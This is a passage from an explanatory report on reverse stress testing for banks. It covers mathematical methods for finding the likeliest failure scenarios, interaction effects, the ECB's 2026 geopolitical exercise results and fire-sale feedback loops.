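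*Prototypical prospection* (Kane, Van Boven and McGraw, 2012) reports four experiments in which people imagined future events in a more stereotyped way than they remembered past ones. A workshop that puts the failure in the past might therefore produce richer stories with less typical causes. But the past event in a premortem is imaginary, so participants have no memories of it and may fall back on the same stereotypes.

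A bank could also ask a language model for causes. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested a related ability in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* They asked models to name in advance the questions on which their own forecasts would disagree, then compared the answers with the disagreements they found by reading several forecasts side by side. The forecasts covered 59 college basketball games and 15 other events. The two sets of questions overlapped less than they would have with randomly shuffled labels. In the basketball test, the overlap was this low even though the models had read the same scouting reports they used to make the forecasts.

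The result suggests that a bank would probably learn more by having a model write many separate accounts of the failure and comparing them than by only asking it for a list of what matters, although forecasting a basketball game is different from explaining a bank's collapse. For the basketball games, five of the nine forecasts produced 61% of the distinct questions that all nine did, and seven produced 83%. The number of distinct questions was still growing at the ninth forecast.

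This comparison finds only points on which the accounts differ, so it cannot reveal an assumption common to all of them. For example, bankers at a workshop in 2006 could easily have all assumed that the mortgage market would stay open.

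## Working backward by calculation

A computer can search far more combinations of risk factors than a workshop could discuss. Analysts must supply the loss function and a joint probability distribution, which describes how likely the risk factors are to take any combination of values.

### The likeliest way to lose a given amount

Let x be the list of movements in the risk factors and f(x) its probability density. Among the many x that cause a loss L(x) of at least ℓ, the standard approach picks the likeliest:

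choose x to maximise f(x), subject to L(x) ≥ ℓ

The problem has an exact solution if the movements follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and the loss is a weighted sum, L(x) = aᵀx = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … The list a contains the exposures, meaning the loss per unit of each factor. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much the factors vary and how closely they move together. The density then depends only on

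d² = xᵀΣ⁻¹x

where d is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a combination is in standard deviations, allowing for correlations. A larger d means a less likely combination, so the task is to find the smallest d at which the loss reaches ℓ.

At that point the gradient of d² has to be a multiple of the gradient of the loss, which gives 2Σ⁻¹x = λa for some number λ. Multiplying both sides by Σ/2 gives x = (λ/2)Σa. Putting this into aᵀx = ℓ gives λ/2 = ℓ/(aᵀΣa), and therefore

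x* = Σa·ℓ/(aᵀΣa), at distance d = ℓ/√(aᵀΣa)

aᵀΣa is the variance of the loss, so d is the number of standard deviations by which the loss must exceed its average. Each factor moves in proportion to its covariance with the loss. The scenario can therefore include a factor to which the bank has no direct exposure, if that factor tends to move with one that directly affects the loss.

Suppose a trading desk holds mortgage securities and has bought protection on some of them from an insurer. Let x₁ be the fall in the securities' prices and x₂ the deterioration in the insurer's finances, each measured in standard deviations. The two have a correlation of 0.5. The desk loses £3 million per unit of x₁ on the securities it has not protected, and £2 million per unit of x₂ because it also owns some of the insurer's bonds. It fails if it loses £19 million.

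Here Σa = (3 + 0.5×2, 0.5×3 + 2) = (4, 3.5), and aᵀΣa = 3×4 + 2×3.5 = 19. The threshold is also 19, so x* = (4, 3.5), at a distance of √19, or about 4.4 standard deviations. The chance of a loss this large is about 1 in 150,000. With no correlation, the most likely failure would be at (4.4, 2.9), 5.3 standard deviations away, and the chance of a loss this large would be about 1 in 15 million.

These probabilities are much less reliable than the scenario. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull, 2026) shows that replacing the Gaussian with a Student t distribution, which makes extreme movements more common, changes the probability but not x*. For the trading desk, a Student t with four degrees of freedom and the same variances raises the chance of failure from 1 in 150,000 to about 1 in 570.

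### Adding an interaction

Correlation makes two shocks more likely to happen together, but in the calculation so far the damage is still the sum of what each would do alone. The insurer's protection breaks this rule. The further the securities fall, the more the insurer owes the desk, and the weaker the insurer is, the less of that debt it can pay. A simple way to include this is to add a product to the loss:

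L(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₁x₂

The formula for x* no longer applies, but a computer can easily find x* numerically. The most likely failure is now at about (2.6, 2.4), only 2.9 standard deviations away.

| Loss in £ million | Correlation | Likeliest failure | Distance | Chance of losing £19 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ + 2x₂ | 0 | (4.4, 2.9) | 5.3 | 1 in 15 million |
| 3x₁ + 2x₂ | 0.5 | (4, 3.5) | 4.4 | 1 in 150,000 |
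| 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₁x₂ | 0.5 | (2.6, 2.4) | 2.9 | 1 in 600 |

At the new failure point, the desk loses about £12.7 million from the two separate exposures and £6.3 million from the interaction. A search without the product term would calculate only the £12.7 million and treat the scenario as safe. However long it ran, it would still report (4, 3.5) as the most likely failure, and the desk would think itself about 250 times safer than it is.

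The interaction matters more here than the correlation, which analysts tend to worry about getting right. The true distance to failure is 2.9 standard deviations. The estimate is 3.6 with the product term and no correlation, and 4.4 with the correlation and no product term. Banks in 2007 had both the securities and the monoline insurers on their lists but, like this desk without the product term, left out the interaction between them.

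### Fixing the loss or fixing the plausibility

Thomas Breuer and Gerald Krenn (2001) instead set a limit on how implausible a scenario may be and looked for the worst loss within it. In the Gaussian case with a weighted sum, the worst loss within distance k is k√(aᵀΣa), and the scenario that causes it lies in the same direction as x*. If k is 4.4, that scenario is again the trading desk's (4, 3.5). This method is useful when a bank has no natural threshold for failure, but it requires choosing k.

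If analysts make the region large enough to contain 99% of all outcomes, the worst loss depends on how many risk factors they include, even irrelevant ones. With two risk factors, k is about 3.0 and the desk's worst loss is £13 million. If the analysts add 28 factors that have nothing to do with the desk, the region has to grow to k = 7.1 and the worst loss rises to £31 million, although the desk's risk has not changed. *Analytical scores for stress scenarios* (Cohort, Corbetta and Laachir, 2021) points out this defect and credits Breuer's later work with removing it by fixing the size of the loss instead. The formula for x* gives the same movements and the same distance for the original factors, however many irrelevant ones the analysts add.

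The defect can return when analysts describe how plausible x* is. Hurlin and colleagues propose scoring x* by the chance that a random combination of movements would be at least as far from normal. For the trading desk, this chance is about 1 in 13,000 with two factors. Adding the 28 irrelevant factors raises it to 94%, which makes an extremely rare failure look ordinary. These scores are comparable only between models with the same number of factors.

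McNeil and Smith (2012) used a measure of plausibility, half-space depth, that avoids this problem and also works when the distribution isn't Gaussian. A scenario's half-space depth is the smallest probability on one side of any straight cut through it. When the distribution is Gaussian and the loss is a weighted sum, the depth of x* is exactly the chance of the loss, 1 in 150,000 for the desk, whatever else the model contains.

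Cohort and colleagues, who work on clearing houses, used the most likely scenario to assess scenarios chosen by hand. Clearing houses stand between buyers and sellers and need funds to cover a member's default. The researchers took euro-area government yields for AAA issuers and for all issuers, and built 264 portfolios that each held one bond and bet against another. The two groups of yields moved in the same way in all six basic stress scenarios. An enriched set added four scenarios in which they moved in opposite ways.

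For a portfolio that held a three-year AAA bond and bet against a three-year bond from the all-issuer group, the best enriched scenario caused 2.2 times the loss of the best basic one and was about 19 times as plausible, measured by density. The basic scenarios mostly missed the risk because the two bonds' gains and losses cancelled out. The researchers made the basic set deliberately crude, so the size of the improvement is weak evidence of what a real clearing house would find. Still, the result shows that a search can find a combination that is both more damaging and more likely than the ones people usually test.

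### Too little data about disasters

All this assumes that analysts know the joint distribution, but they have to estimate it from historical data, which contain few extreme losses. A loss that happens once in 1,000 trading days will appear about once in four years of data.

*Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood* (Glasserman, Kang and Kang, 2013) starts from days with large losses and estimates the average movement of the risk factors on those days. In the Gaussian case, that average lies on the same line as x*, slightly further out. The method then adjusts the average for how common extreme movements are, to estimate scenarios for losses larger than those in the data. It also gives a confidence region, so a bank can see how uncertain the scenario is.

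That uncertainty can be large. In *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas* (2024), Zhou and Nolde tested the method on 500 simulated histories of 3,000 observations each, with two risk factors and a threshold that losses exceeded 1% of the time. On average, its estimates were within 2% of the correct scenario, but the typical error in a single history was 8% for one factor and 13% for the other. Their best method reduced these errors to about 2% and 5%. It uses a vine copula, which builds a joint distribution from relationships between pairs of variables and can let each pair behave differently in extreme conditions. Their *Extreme value techniques for stress scenario selection under elliptical symmetry and beyond* (2025) extends Glasserman and colleagues' method to handle sparse data better.

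The correct scenario lies exactly on the boundary of failure, so an unbiased estimate falls short of that boundary about half the time. In the simulations, only 47% to 50% of the scenarios from the three least biased methods caused a loss as large as the threshold. A fourth method, which overshot by about 2% on average, reached the threshold 95% of the time. The biased method may therefore be better for a bank that wants to be sure its scenario causes a failure.

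*Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (Deo, 2026) uses a mathematical result that as a loss threshold rises, the scenarios that exceed it cluster more tightly around the most likely of them. The method therefore stretches ordinary observations. It multiplies the largest movement in each observation by a chosen number s, and smaller movements by less. With s = 2, for example, movements of 9 and 2 become 18 and about 2.8. The method then keeps only the stretched observations that cause a large enough loss.

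Deo tested this on a simulated reinsurance market with 10 sources of loss and 30 firms, using samples of 250 to 1,000 observations. He compared the method with a Gaussian copula, a common model in which each factor has its own distribution but the factors depend on one another as they would under a bell curve. At a threshold that true losses exceeded once in 1,000 times, 100,000 draws should have contained about 100 failures, but the Gaussian copula produced none. It made joint extremes far too rare, even though Deo had given it the correct distribution for each factor. The stretched observations closely reproduced both the distribution of large losses and the number of firms in distress.

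Stretching also outperformed the copula in a simulated network of 30 banks, under three arrangements of the debts between them. In both experiments, however, Deo supplied the rule that turned shocks into losses, including who failed to pay whom. The results are good evidence that the method can find dangerous shocks when analysts know the links, but the experiments didn't test whether it can find links they don't know about.

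Sparviero and Viola (2025), in *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios*, start from a fall in one type of asset and estimate how the others would probably move at the same time. Although they call this a reverse stress test, the user chooses the shock, and nothing in the calculation requires a portfolio to fail. It is closer to a forward test with the missing details filled in. If the returns are Gaussian and the first asset moves by s, the most likely movement of the others is

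μ₋₁ + Σ₋₁,₁(s − μ₁)/Σ₁₁

where μ₁ and μ₋₁ are the average returns of the first asset and the others, Σ₁₁ is the variance of the first, and Σ₋₁,₁ contains its covariances with the others.

In Sparviero and Viola's main example, European government bonds fall by 11% over 58 trading days. Across 1,000 simulations, the median result is a 12% rise in European shares and an 11% rise in American shares, because bonds and shares tended to move in opposite directions in the five years of data. A fund holding both would therefore look well protected. However, this scenario relies mostly on how shares behaved in fairly ordinary markets, because the method divides the 11% into equal falls of about 0.2% a day, or 1% a week, and movements of that size are common. Sparviero and Viola warn that correlations change in a crisis, and in one simulation out of twenty, American shares fall by at least 34%.

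Other methods search for a changed probability model. In *Stressing Dynamic Loss Models*, Kroell, Pesenti and Jaimungal (2023) model an insurer whose claims arrive at random. They require some measure of its extreme losses to be worse, then find the smallest change in the probabilities that would make it so. Claims arrive at a constant rate in the original model, but in the changed one their frequency and size both depend on the date and on how much the insurer has already lost.

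This pattern arises because the calculation gives more weight to histories that end badly, and it describes what those histories have in common. An analyst could easily mistake it for feedback, in which early claims cause later ones, but establishing a cause would require separate evidence.

### More than one way to fail

The most likely scenario can be a poor summary if a bank can fail in quite different ways. Suppose the trading desk would also lose £19 million if a certain currency rose by 3 standard deviations, whatever happened to the securities or the insurer. The chance of such a rise is about 1 in 740. The interaction failure is slightly nearer, at 2.9 standard deviations, so a search for the most likely scenario would find only that failure. Yet the currency accounts for about 45% of the desk's total risk of failure, and a stronger insurer would not reduce that part of the risk.

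With ten such currencies that move independently, the chance that at least one causes failure is about 1 in 75, eight times the chance of the interaction failure. The search would still return none of them. This is the same mistake as ranking a workshop's scenarios one at a time, but it's harder to notice because an optimiser's single answer looks definitive.

Zhou and Nolde found a real example in a bank's portfolio of five currencies, using daily data from August 2008 to June 2020. Large losses sometimes came when the Canadian and Australian dollars rose, and sometimes when they fell. A statistical procedure split the days into one group in which losses rose strongly with the Canadian dollar and another in which they rose when it fell. Most days in the second group came from the winter of 2015–16 and from March to June 2020.

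The standard definition of the most likely scenario would capture only one of these patterns, so Zhou and Nolde searched within each group separately. They suggest that the market had two regimes, but the bank may also have changed its positions over the years. If it no longer holds the positions that lost money in 2020, the second scenario describes only a past risk.

Supervisors' own tests have a related weakness. Pritsker (2017) notes in *Choosing Stress Scenarios for Systemic Risk Through Dimension Reduction* that these tests ensure banks have enough capital for the scenarios tested, but leave it unclear how banks would cope with other plausible ones.

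Hurlin and colleagues designed their method to report several scenarios. Their framework, written with the ECB's 2026 exercise in mind, includes no results from an actual bank. Each scenario combines a geopolitical index, such as one based on newspaper coverage of wars and tensions, with ordinary economic variables. Equations turn these into default rates for each sector, then into losses on corporate loans and a new CET1 ratio. A numerical search finds the most likely scenario that pushes the ratio below its threshold. They call this scenario the design point, a term from structural engineering.

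They repeat the search from many different starting points, since a search that begins near one failure region may never reach another. They also fix the geopolitical index at several levels and work out what else would have to go wrong at each. They keep every failure whose squared distance is within a margin ε of the smallest. In the trading desk's case, a margin of 1 would keep both the interaction failure (squared distance 8.5) and the currency failure (9). Finally, they choose a short list, typically of 5 to 12 scenarios, by starting from the design point and repeatedly adding the candidate furthest from those already chosen. This gives the board distinct scenarios rather than many versions of one, such as a housing crash.

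The threshold in their formula needs correcting before anyone uses it for the ECB's exercise. They multiply the starting CET1 ratio by 0.97 to represent a fall of 300 basis points. For the hypothetical bank, that lowers the ratio from 12% to 11.64% instead of 9%, so a loss of £180 million would reach the threshold instead of £1.5 billion. A search using the smaller figure would find much milder crises, many of them irrelevant to a bank in real trouble. Subtracting 0.03 from the starting ratio fixes this without changing the rest of the method.

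### How far a search can go beyond the data

These methods can find failures that have never happened. A joint distribution gives a probability to combinations of movements that do not appear together in the data, so the search can find a new combination of familiar shocks. It can also find larger shocks than any on record; Deo's stretched observations are an example. How far to trust such scenarios depends on whether the factors would be related in a disaster as they are in the data or the chosen distribution. A version of Sparviero and Viola's method that reuses past returns, however, can only repeat movements that have already occurred, and they found that it drew on the same few days repeatedly.

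Calculation might also find an interaction that nobody has proposed. Banks often have no explicit formula for L, only a record of how much a portfolio lost on each day. Zhou and Nolde faced this with their currencies and estimated how losses depend on the risk factors, using a statistical method that allows for curved relationships. The trading desk could do the same. When both of its risk factors move by one standard deviation, it loses £6 million instead of the £5 million expected from its separate exposures. With enough days like that, a flexible statistical model could detect the product term even if nobody had thought about the insurer's debts.

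This works only if the interaction leaves traces in ordinary times. Suppose the insurer pays every claim in full until the day it collapses. The desk's records would then show no interaction, and the best statistical model would fit them without including one. Many of the reactions that matter in a crisis are similarly absent from earlier records, such as when overnight lenders stop renewing loans they have renewed every morning for years.

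These searches also cannot report a factor that is missing from the model. If the desk's analysts leave out the insurer, x has no entry for its finances, and no scenario can include them. The desk's records might show unexplained losses on days when the insurer was weak. That would be a reason to look for a missing factor, but a person would have to identify it. Kroell and colleagues' method has a similar mathematical limit. It considers only changed models that agree with the original on which events are impossible, so it can make an unlikely event common but cannot raise the probability of an event to which the original gives zero probability.

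Hurlin and colleagues' equations show how much this can leave out. They allow a geopolitical crisis to cause defaults, reduce what the bank recovers from borrowers and increase its risk-weighted assets. They contain no equation for whether other institutions keep lending to the bank, and the paper lists liquidity as a future addition. If the hypothetical bank used them, the search could examine millions of scenarios involving wars, tariffs and recessions without finding one in which the overnight lenders refused to renew their £40 billion.

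## What supervisors found when banks did it

Most of the searches described so far were demonstrations on simulated data or on one portfolio. Supervisors see tests that banks run on their whole business, with their own models and staff. In 2026, the ECB published the results of 110 such tests, which showed several faults that earlier reviews had already found.

### Surveys and reviews before 2026

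In April 2012, the Basel Committee published a review of how countries were applying its 2009 principles. The Committee's *Supervisory and bank stress testing* (2017) says the review covered only the principles for supervisors. The review therefore did not examine whether banks were following Principle 9 by looking for scenarios that could threaten their viability.

The 2017 report includes a survey of 54 banks in 24 countries, completed in 2016. According to its summary, two-thirds of the banks ran reverse stress tests; the main text gives nearly three-quarters. The Committee called the high share surprising, since few supervisors ran or required such tests. But 20 of the 54 were among the world's most systemically important banks, and all 54 were reporting on their own practice, so the share among ordinary banks was probably lower.

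The most common starting point was a minimum level of capital or liquidity. The report describes one bank that worked backward from the legal minimum for capital. For each type of risk separately, it worked out how far the relevant risk factors would have to move to breach the minimum. It then weighted these movements by their importance to its business and combined them into one set of shocks to the whole bank. Finally, its staff considered what events could produce that combination.

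Whether this method reveals an interaction depends on how the bank calculates the loss from the combined shocks. The trading desk from the earlier calculation fails if it loses £19 million, and its loss in millions is 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₁x₂. For either shock to cause that loss alone, the desk's mortgage securities would have to fall by 6.3 standard deviations or the insurer would have to weaken by 9.5. If the analysts combine half of each movement, adding the two separate losses gives £19 million, but the full loss function gives £34 million. Analysts who run the combined shocks through the full function will notice the extra £15 million and can look for the reason. They will miss it if they only add the separate losses or if their model has no product term.

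The survey also found that banks mostly tested capital and liquidity separately. Only about a fifth had fully combined the two or regularly tested them together. Capital tests usually covered the next one to three years, and most liquidity tests covered the next one to three months. The hypothetical bank with £40 billion of overnight loans could easily pass both tests, because its lenders leave within a week over losses it could survive.

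The Bank of England also said in 2014 that the weaker banks had not validated some important stress-testing models and had used others that had failed validation. By 2016, independent review of models was standard, but oversight was still weaker for models outside the traditional areas of risk modelling. Weak validation matters for reverse stress tests because they often push a model towards losses much larger than any in its data.

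The ECB (2020) examined the capital assessments that 37 banks submitted in April 2019. These assessments, known as ICAAPs (internal capital adequacy assessment processes), include the banks' own stress tests. All 37 banks tested themselves against adverse scenarios, but they tended to use only a few, and these seemed too mild. The FSA had made much the same complaint in 2006.

Many banks also had no systematic way to notice new threats, and stress testing was often just an annual task for the finance department. The minimum capital ratios that banks set for themselves often came from managers' intuition, so a reverse stress test that starts from such a ratio is only as meaningful as that intuition. The ECB relied on what the banks had written, so their actual practice may have been better or worse.

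### One target for 110 banks

By July 2025, the ECB had announced a reverse stress test on geopolitical risk (Insurance Journal, *ECB Stress Test to Ask Banks Which Geopolitical Risks Would Hurt*, 2025). It set out the task on 12 December (ECB, 2025). Each bank had to devise a crisis that met the target of at least 300 basis points, report the effects on its liquidity, and describe how it would respond.

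The ECB based the 300 basis point figure on the past 15 to 20 years, which include the global financial crisis and the euro area's debt crisis. In the EU banking sectors that lost capital in a given year, the median fall was about 225 to 250 basis points. The ECB therefore considered 300 conservative but not excessive. About a fifth of the banks chose a higher target.

The hypothetical bank's CET1 ratio would fall about as much as a whole banking sector's does in a bad year, which is mild for a single bank in serious trouble. The ratio would still be 9%, twice the international minimum of 4.5%.

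### Different wars, similar losses

Banks could name up to five events that set off their scenario. The most common were military conflicts, supply chain disruptions, sanctions, a loss of confidence in the economy, political instability and cyberattacks. The conflicts they mentioned most often included an escalation of the war in Ukraine, trade disruption between China and the United States, and tensions in the Taiwan Strait.

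The ECB took this variety as a sign that the exercise was useful. But the scenarios differed less in how they reduced the banks' capital. Most banks expected the damage to come mainly through the real economy, in a recession or a slump with high inflation. Borrowers defaulted, or falling interest rates reduced what the bank earned from lending. Banks with large trading businesses also lost fees and trading income.

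How damage spreads matters more for finding interaction failures than what starts it, and ordinary forward tests already cover defaults in a recession. Some of the similarity between banks' results may come from how the ECB grouped them, since an average would hide a bank with an unusual mechanism.

The ECB also found mistakes in individual submissions. In some, loan losses fell during the crisis, and some banks expected unrealistic growth in their lending. The ECB advised banks to consider several scenarios, which is sensible because a single one can miss a lot.

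### Did the scenarios follow the news?

About a quarter of the banks named a conflict in the Middle East that included the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil and gas exports. This had happened by the time the ECB published its results on 31 July 2026. *Crisis?*, a Risk.net article, dates the war in Iran and the closure to late February, just under three months after the ECB gave banks the task.

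By 5 March, ECB supervisor Pedro Machado had said in an interview that he saw little direct danger to banks from the war and was more concerned that a weaker economy would hurt them later (Canepa, 2026, *Euro zone banks face multiple threats from Iran war, ECB supervisor says*). *Supervisory stress testing expectations and impacts on European banks* (2026), which the software company FIS completed in mid-March, describes the strait as effectively closed.

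Banks had probably not submitted their tests when the war began. The exercise was part of the 2026 ICAAP, and the banks in the ECB's earlier review had submitted theirs in April. If the timetable was similar in 2026, banks had about a month to change their scenarios in response.

KPMG's *2026 ECB geopolitical stress test results* reports that banks had mostly decided on their scenarios well before the fighting began, so most may not have rewritten them in March. KPMG advises banks, which puts it in a good position to know but also gives it a reason to present them favourably. The ECB's figures give its account some support, because if banks had widely rewritten their scenarios, more than a quarter would presumably have included the strait. Some of that quarter may still have added it late, and only dated drafts could show how many.

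KPMG thought the banks' focus on energy looked prescient, since many had modelled how higher energy prices would lead to insolvencies and unemployment. *Crisis?* says in its headline that the stress test "failed to see Strait", and notes that some banks had focused mainly on tariffs, which had been upsetting world trade when the ECB first announced the exercise. Both views are partly right, because a bank could get the rise in energy prices right without naming its cause. Leaving out the strait was also not necessarily a mistake, because the ECB had asked for the scenario most relevant to each bank, which need not be the most likely one.

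People had worried about the strait's closure for decades, so even a bank that named it in January had not discovered an unknown danger. The less familiar effects came later, when the conflict also disrupted supplies of helium, urea and synthetic polymers, which many factories and farms need. KPMG found that few banks had enough data to trace these shortages along supply chains to the borrowers they would hurt, so a bank could have predicted the conflict without foreseeing which of its loans would go bad.

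### Capital disappears, but the lenders stay

Liquidity was the weakest part of the exercise. Several banks projected no meaningful strain on their liquidity, despite a large loss of capital. At the start, the middle half of banks had liquidity coverage ratios between 175% and 204%. After a year of the hypothetical crisis, that range was 150% to 185%.

Banks looked more vulnerable in foreign currencies, where some fell below the required 100%. Others projected little or no change in their foreign-currency liquidity. That is hard to believe of a bank that funds long-term dollar loans with short-term dollar borrowing, because it has to keep finding dollar lenders during a geopolitical crisis.

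Ten years after the survey in which only a fifth of banks regularly tested capital and liquidity together, many still modelled the link between them poorly. A bank's losses can frighten its lenders, and this is one of the best-known interactions in banking. These banks started their tests from a large loss of capital and still left it out, and it was the supervisor who noticed the omission.

### Cyberattacks, suppliers and AI

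Banks could list up to five operational problems that might arise in their scenario. The ECB published the number of banks that named each type:

| Type of problem | Banks that named it | Banks that put it first |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 86 | 57 |
| Disruption of services from outside suppliers | 44 | 11 |
| Clients, products and business practices | 41 | 14 |
| Execution, delivery and process management | 28 | 4 |
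| External fraud | 28 | 6 |
| Other IT-related risks | 14 | 0 |
| Internal fraud | 10 | 4 |
| Damage to physical assets | 10 | 0 |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | 3 | 0 |
| Others | 28 | 12 |

Several of the 24 banks that did not list cyberattacks had still included attacks on outside infrastructure in their main scenario, and counted the damage mostly as losses on loans.

At least 20 of the 110 banks must have named both cyberattacks and supplier disruption, because the two counts, 86 and 44, add up to 130. The table does not show whether any of them connected the two risks, for example in a scenario where an attack on one supplier stops several banks from making payments.

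The table has no category for AI, so a bank worried about its AI fraud detector could have listed it under suppliers, process management, other IT risks or "others". The table therefore doesn't show whether any bank considered AI. If banks chose from these same categories when they filled in the form, the form didn't prompt them to think about AI.

A list of separate problems is also a poor way to describe interaction failures. The earlier loop of blocked and resent payments involves a supplier, a process and the customers, and a bank that had to put it in one category would leave out how the three interact.

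### What the banks planned to do

Each bank also described its management actions. The ECB grouped them by how much they depended on conditions outside the bank. The most common were:

| Dependence on outside conditions | Planned action | Share of banks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Sell portfolios or other assets | 40% |
| Direct | Change interest rates on deposits or loans | 39% |
| Direct | Change the mix of funding | 35% |
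| Direct | Raise new capital | 22% |
| Partial | Suspend dividends or cut other distributions | 59% |
| Partial | Manage exposures | 57% |
| Partial | Reduce or stop new business | 50% |
| Partial | Tighten lending standards | 47% |
| Partial | Hedge | 44% |
| Small | Strengthen IT and recovery from cyberattacks | 74% |
| Small | Monitor risks more closely | 60% |
| Small | Cut costs | 44% |

The banks that estimated the effect of these actions expected them to repair a considerable part of the damage. The ECB found most of the plans reasonable for each bank alone, but its warning about many banks acting at once covered changes in interest rates, dividend cuts and tighter lending standards as well as asset sales.

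Some plans were also too optimistic about how outsiders would respond. Some banks expected to raise capital in bad markets or sell loans at ambitious prices. Others planned to cancel payments on capital instruments (securities that count toward a bank's capital) without a solid understanding of how investors would react. Cancelling these payments saves money, but it may alarm investors from whom the bank will soon need to raise more.

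The ECB treats recovery from cyberattacks as largely independent of outside conditions. This may be too optimistic, because banks that rely on the same supplier or the same few security specialists could all need help at the same time.

The overlap between plans is the result closest to a discovered interaction. No bank could have found it alone, since each knew only its own plan. The supervisor found it by comparing 110 submissions. The FSA had hoped to find common causes of failure in much the same way when it introduced its own rule. The danger of simultaneous sales was already well known, but the comparison showed how many banks had plans that could contribute to it.

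### The case that the exercise worked

The ECB (2026) presented the exercise as largely successful. Banks generally produced scenarios that made economic sense and reflected their own vulnerabilities. A single scenario could not have been equally relevant to all 110 banks.

In 2019, banks could choose scenarios that were too mild. The 2026 target also prevented this by requiring them to find a scenario in which they would lose three percentage points of capital. Some banks could reach that loss only with implausibly large shocks, but this at least gave supervisors a reason to question their models.

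The ECB also let banks use their own assumptions. The ordinary EU-wide test, which the European Banking Authority runs with the ECB, assumes that a bank's balance sheet keeps the same size and composition, and limits some of the results. Those rules make banks easier to compare, but they hide any bank's expectation that it will keep growing through a deep recession. In the reverse test, supervisors could see such expectations and challenge them.

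Banks also had some reason to be candid. The results would not change Pillar 2 guidance, the extra capital that the ECB recommends to each bank after stress tests, but faults in the work could still affect binding requirements through the ECB's assessment of a bank's governance. A careless submission was therefore riskier for a bank than an alarming one. The extra work was modest too, because the exercise replaced a stress test that banks would otherwise have had to submit.

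In Central Banking's *The ECB's geopolitical stress test needs a price*, an academic called the design elegant but argued that it lacked a price. Only a market could price insurance against such a geopolitical event, and no such market exists. The missing price is a problem for a board, which has to decide how much to spend on preventing a scenario without a good estimate of its probability. It matters less when the test is used to find scenarios.

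### Did any bank learn of a new danger?

The published results don't show whether the dangers banks named were new to them. They show only what those dangers were, how much capital the banks lost in their scenarios and what they planned to do. The ECB would also need to know what each bank was already worried about. A scenario involving Taiwan, for example, might have been new to one board but familiar to another that had discussed it every year since 2021.

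The main weaknesses the ECB reported, such as poor liquidity models and unrealistic plans, are problems that supervisors found in the banks' work. Finding them is valuable, but it is different from a bank learning something about the world by working backward. The results also cannot show that working backward was responsible for what banks learned, because no comparable group of banks put the same effort into a forward test.

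Becker (2026) reports in *EZB* that the ECB imposed new qualitative measures on 78 banks in 2026, mostly about credit risk, internal governance and operational risk. He does not link any of them to the reverse stress test.

Supervisors could get better evidence with a fairly simple change. Before the exercise, each bank could give its supervisor a dated copy of its risk register (its list of known risks) and of its latest stress scenarios. Afterwards, someone who had not taken part could mark every step in the new scenario that was missing from both. This would distinguish those steps from dangers the bank had already recorded, although someone at the bank might still have known about them.

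Banks also struggle to act on dangers they have already recorded. Bentzien's *EZB/Elderson* reports an October 2026 speech on climate and nature risks by Frank Elderson, a member of the ECB's executive board. In only 15% of cases, banks' capital assessments covered all the risks that the banks themselves considered material. Elderson argued that, to deal with unknown dangers, banks need enough spare capital, liquidity and operational capacity to absorb surprises, as well as scenarios.

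### Questions for a finished test

A reviewer with a completed reverse stress test can check for many of these problems by asking:

- **When did the team choose this scenario, and what was in the news?** Dated drafts are better evidence than people's memories.
- **Which steps were missing from the risk register before the test?** If there are none, the bank may have measured a known danger more accurately, but it has not found a new one.
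- **How large is the loss from each shock alone, and from all of them together?** If the combined loss is just the sum, either the shocks do not interact or the model leaves the interaction out. The team should know which.
- **What do the lenders do on the day they learn of the loss?** The answer should cover each important currency. If they do nothing, the team should explain why.
- **Does anything move in a surprising direction?** Falling loan losses in a recession may have a good explanation, but they are more likely to be a mistake.
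- **Has anyone independent checked the models for losses this large?** A model that works well in ordinary years may be useless here.
- **Who else has to cooperate for the rescue plan to work?** For an asset sale, the team should be able to name likely buyers and say why they would still have money.
- **Where would a failure that involved several departments or an AI system appear?** If the form has no place for it, the team should describe it in words.
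- **What did the bank change because of the test?** It might have ended a contract, lowered a limit or found a second source of funding. If it changed nothing, someone should be able to say why the scenario was acceptable.

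## Including the reactions of other institutions

A bank that tests only itself usually assumes that other institutions carry on as normal, and it cannot compare its plans with theirs as the ECB can with its 110 submissions.

A bank that leaves other institutions' reactions out of its reverse stress test has practical reasons for doing so. It knows which bonds and loans it holds, but not which of its rivals hold the same ones or how much they borrowed to buy them. Its models take market prices as given, so simulated sales of any size don't push prices down. The rules require it to test only its own companies, so usually no one is assigned to predict what other firms will do.

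In Principle 8 of its 2009 principles, the Basel Committee told banks to aim to account for feedback and interactions across the whole system. It warned that these could turn an isolated event into a crisis that threatens even large, well-capitalised banks. It suggested using expert judgement but did not explain how to calculate the effect.

### Bond sales that cause more bond sales

In an invented example, a group of investment funds holds £60 billion of long-term government bonds, bought with £20 billion of the investors' own money (the funds' equity) and £40 billion of borrowing. The funds' leverage, the value of the bonds divided by the equity, is three. Bond prices fall when yields, the returns on offer to new buyers, rise. A rise of one percentage point in yields cuts the price of these bonds by 20%.

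If nobody reacts, each point costs the funds £12 billion, and their equity is gone after a rise of 1.67 points.

Suppose the funds sell bonds to keep their leverage at three. After yields rise by one point, they have £48 billion of bonds and £8 billion of equity, so their leverage is six. To bring it back to three, they have to sell £24 billion of bonds. If each £1 billion of sales adds 2.5 basis points to yields, these sales add 60 basis points, or 0.6 points.

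That increase causes more losses and more sales. Let s be the starting rise, which the funds did not cause, and y the total rise. The funds sell £24 billion for each point of y, which adds 0.6y to yields, so

y = s + 0.6y

If k is the further rise that each point of rise causes, here 0.6, then

y = s/(1 − k)

The total rise is therefore 2.5 times the starting rise, so a starting rise of 0.67 points is enough to reach 1.67 points and wipe out the funds. The successive rounds, 0.67 + 0.40 + 0.24 + 0.14 and so on, add up to the same total.

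This can happen even if every fund acts sensibly. If yields rise by one point, a fund with £1 billion of the bonds sells £0.4 billion, which adds one basis point to yields. Its analyst can reasonably ignore so small an effect. But sixty such funds add 60 basis points, and sixty analysts running separate reverse stress tests would all conclude that their funds can withstand a rise of up to 1.67 points.

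The formula assumes that prices fall before any fund can sell, so all the funds sell at the final price. This is close to the worst case. If they could sell each batch before its effect reached the price, an initial rise of 0.67 points would grow to only about 1.3, and they would keep £7 billion of their equity. The buyers would bear some of the loss instead. Analysts therefore need to know how quickly prices respond to sales as well as how much.

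### What happens as k approaches 1

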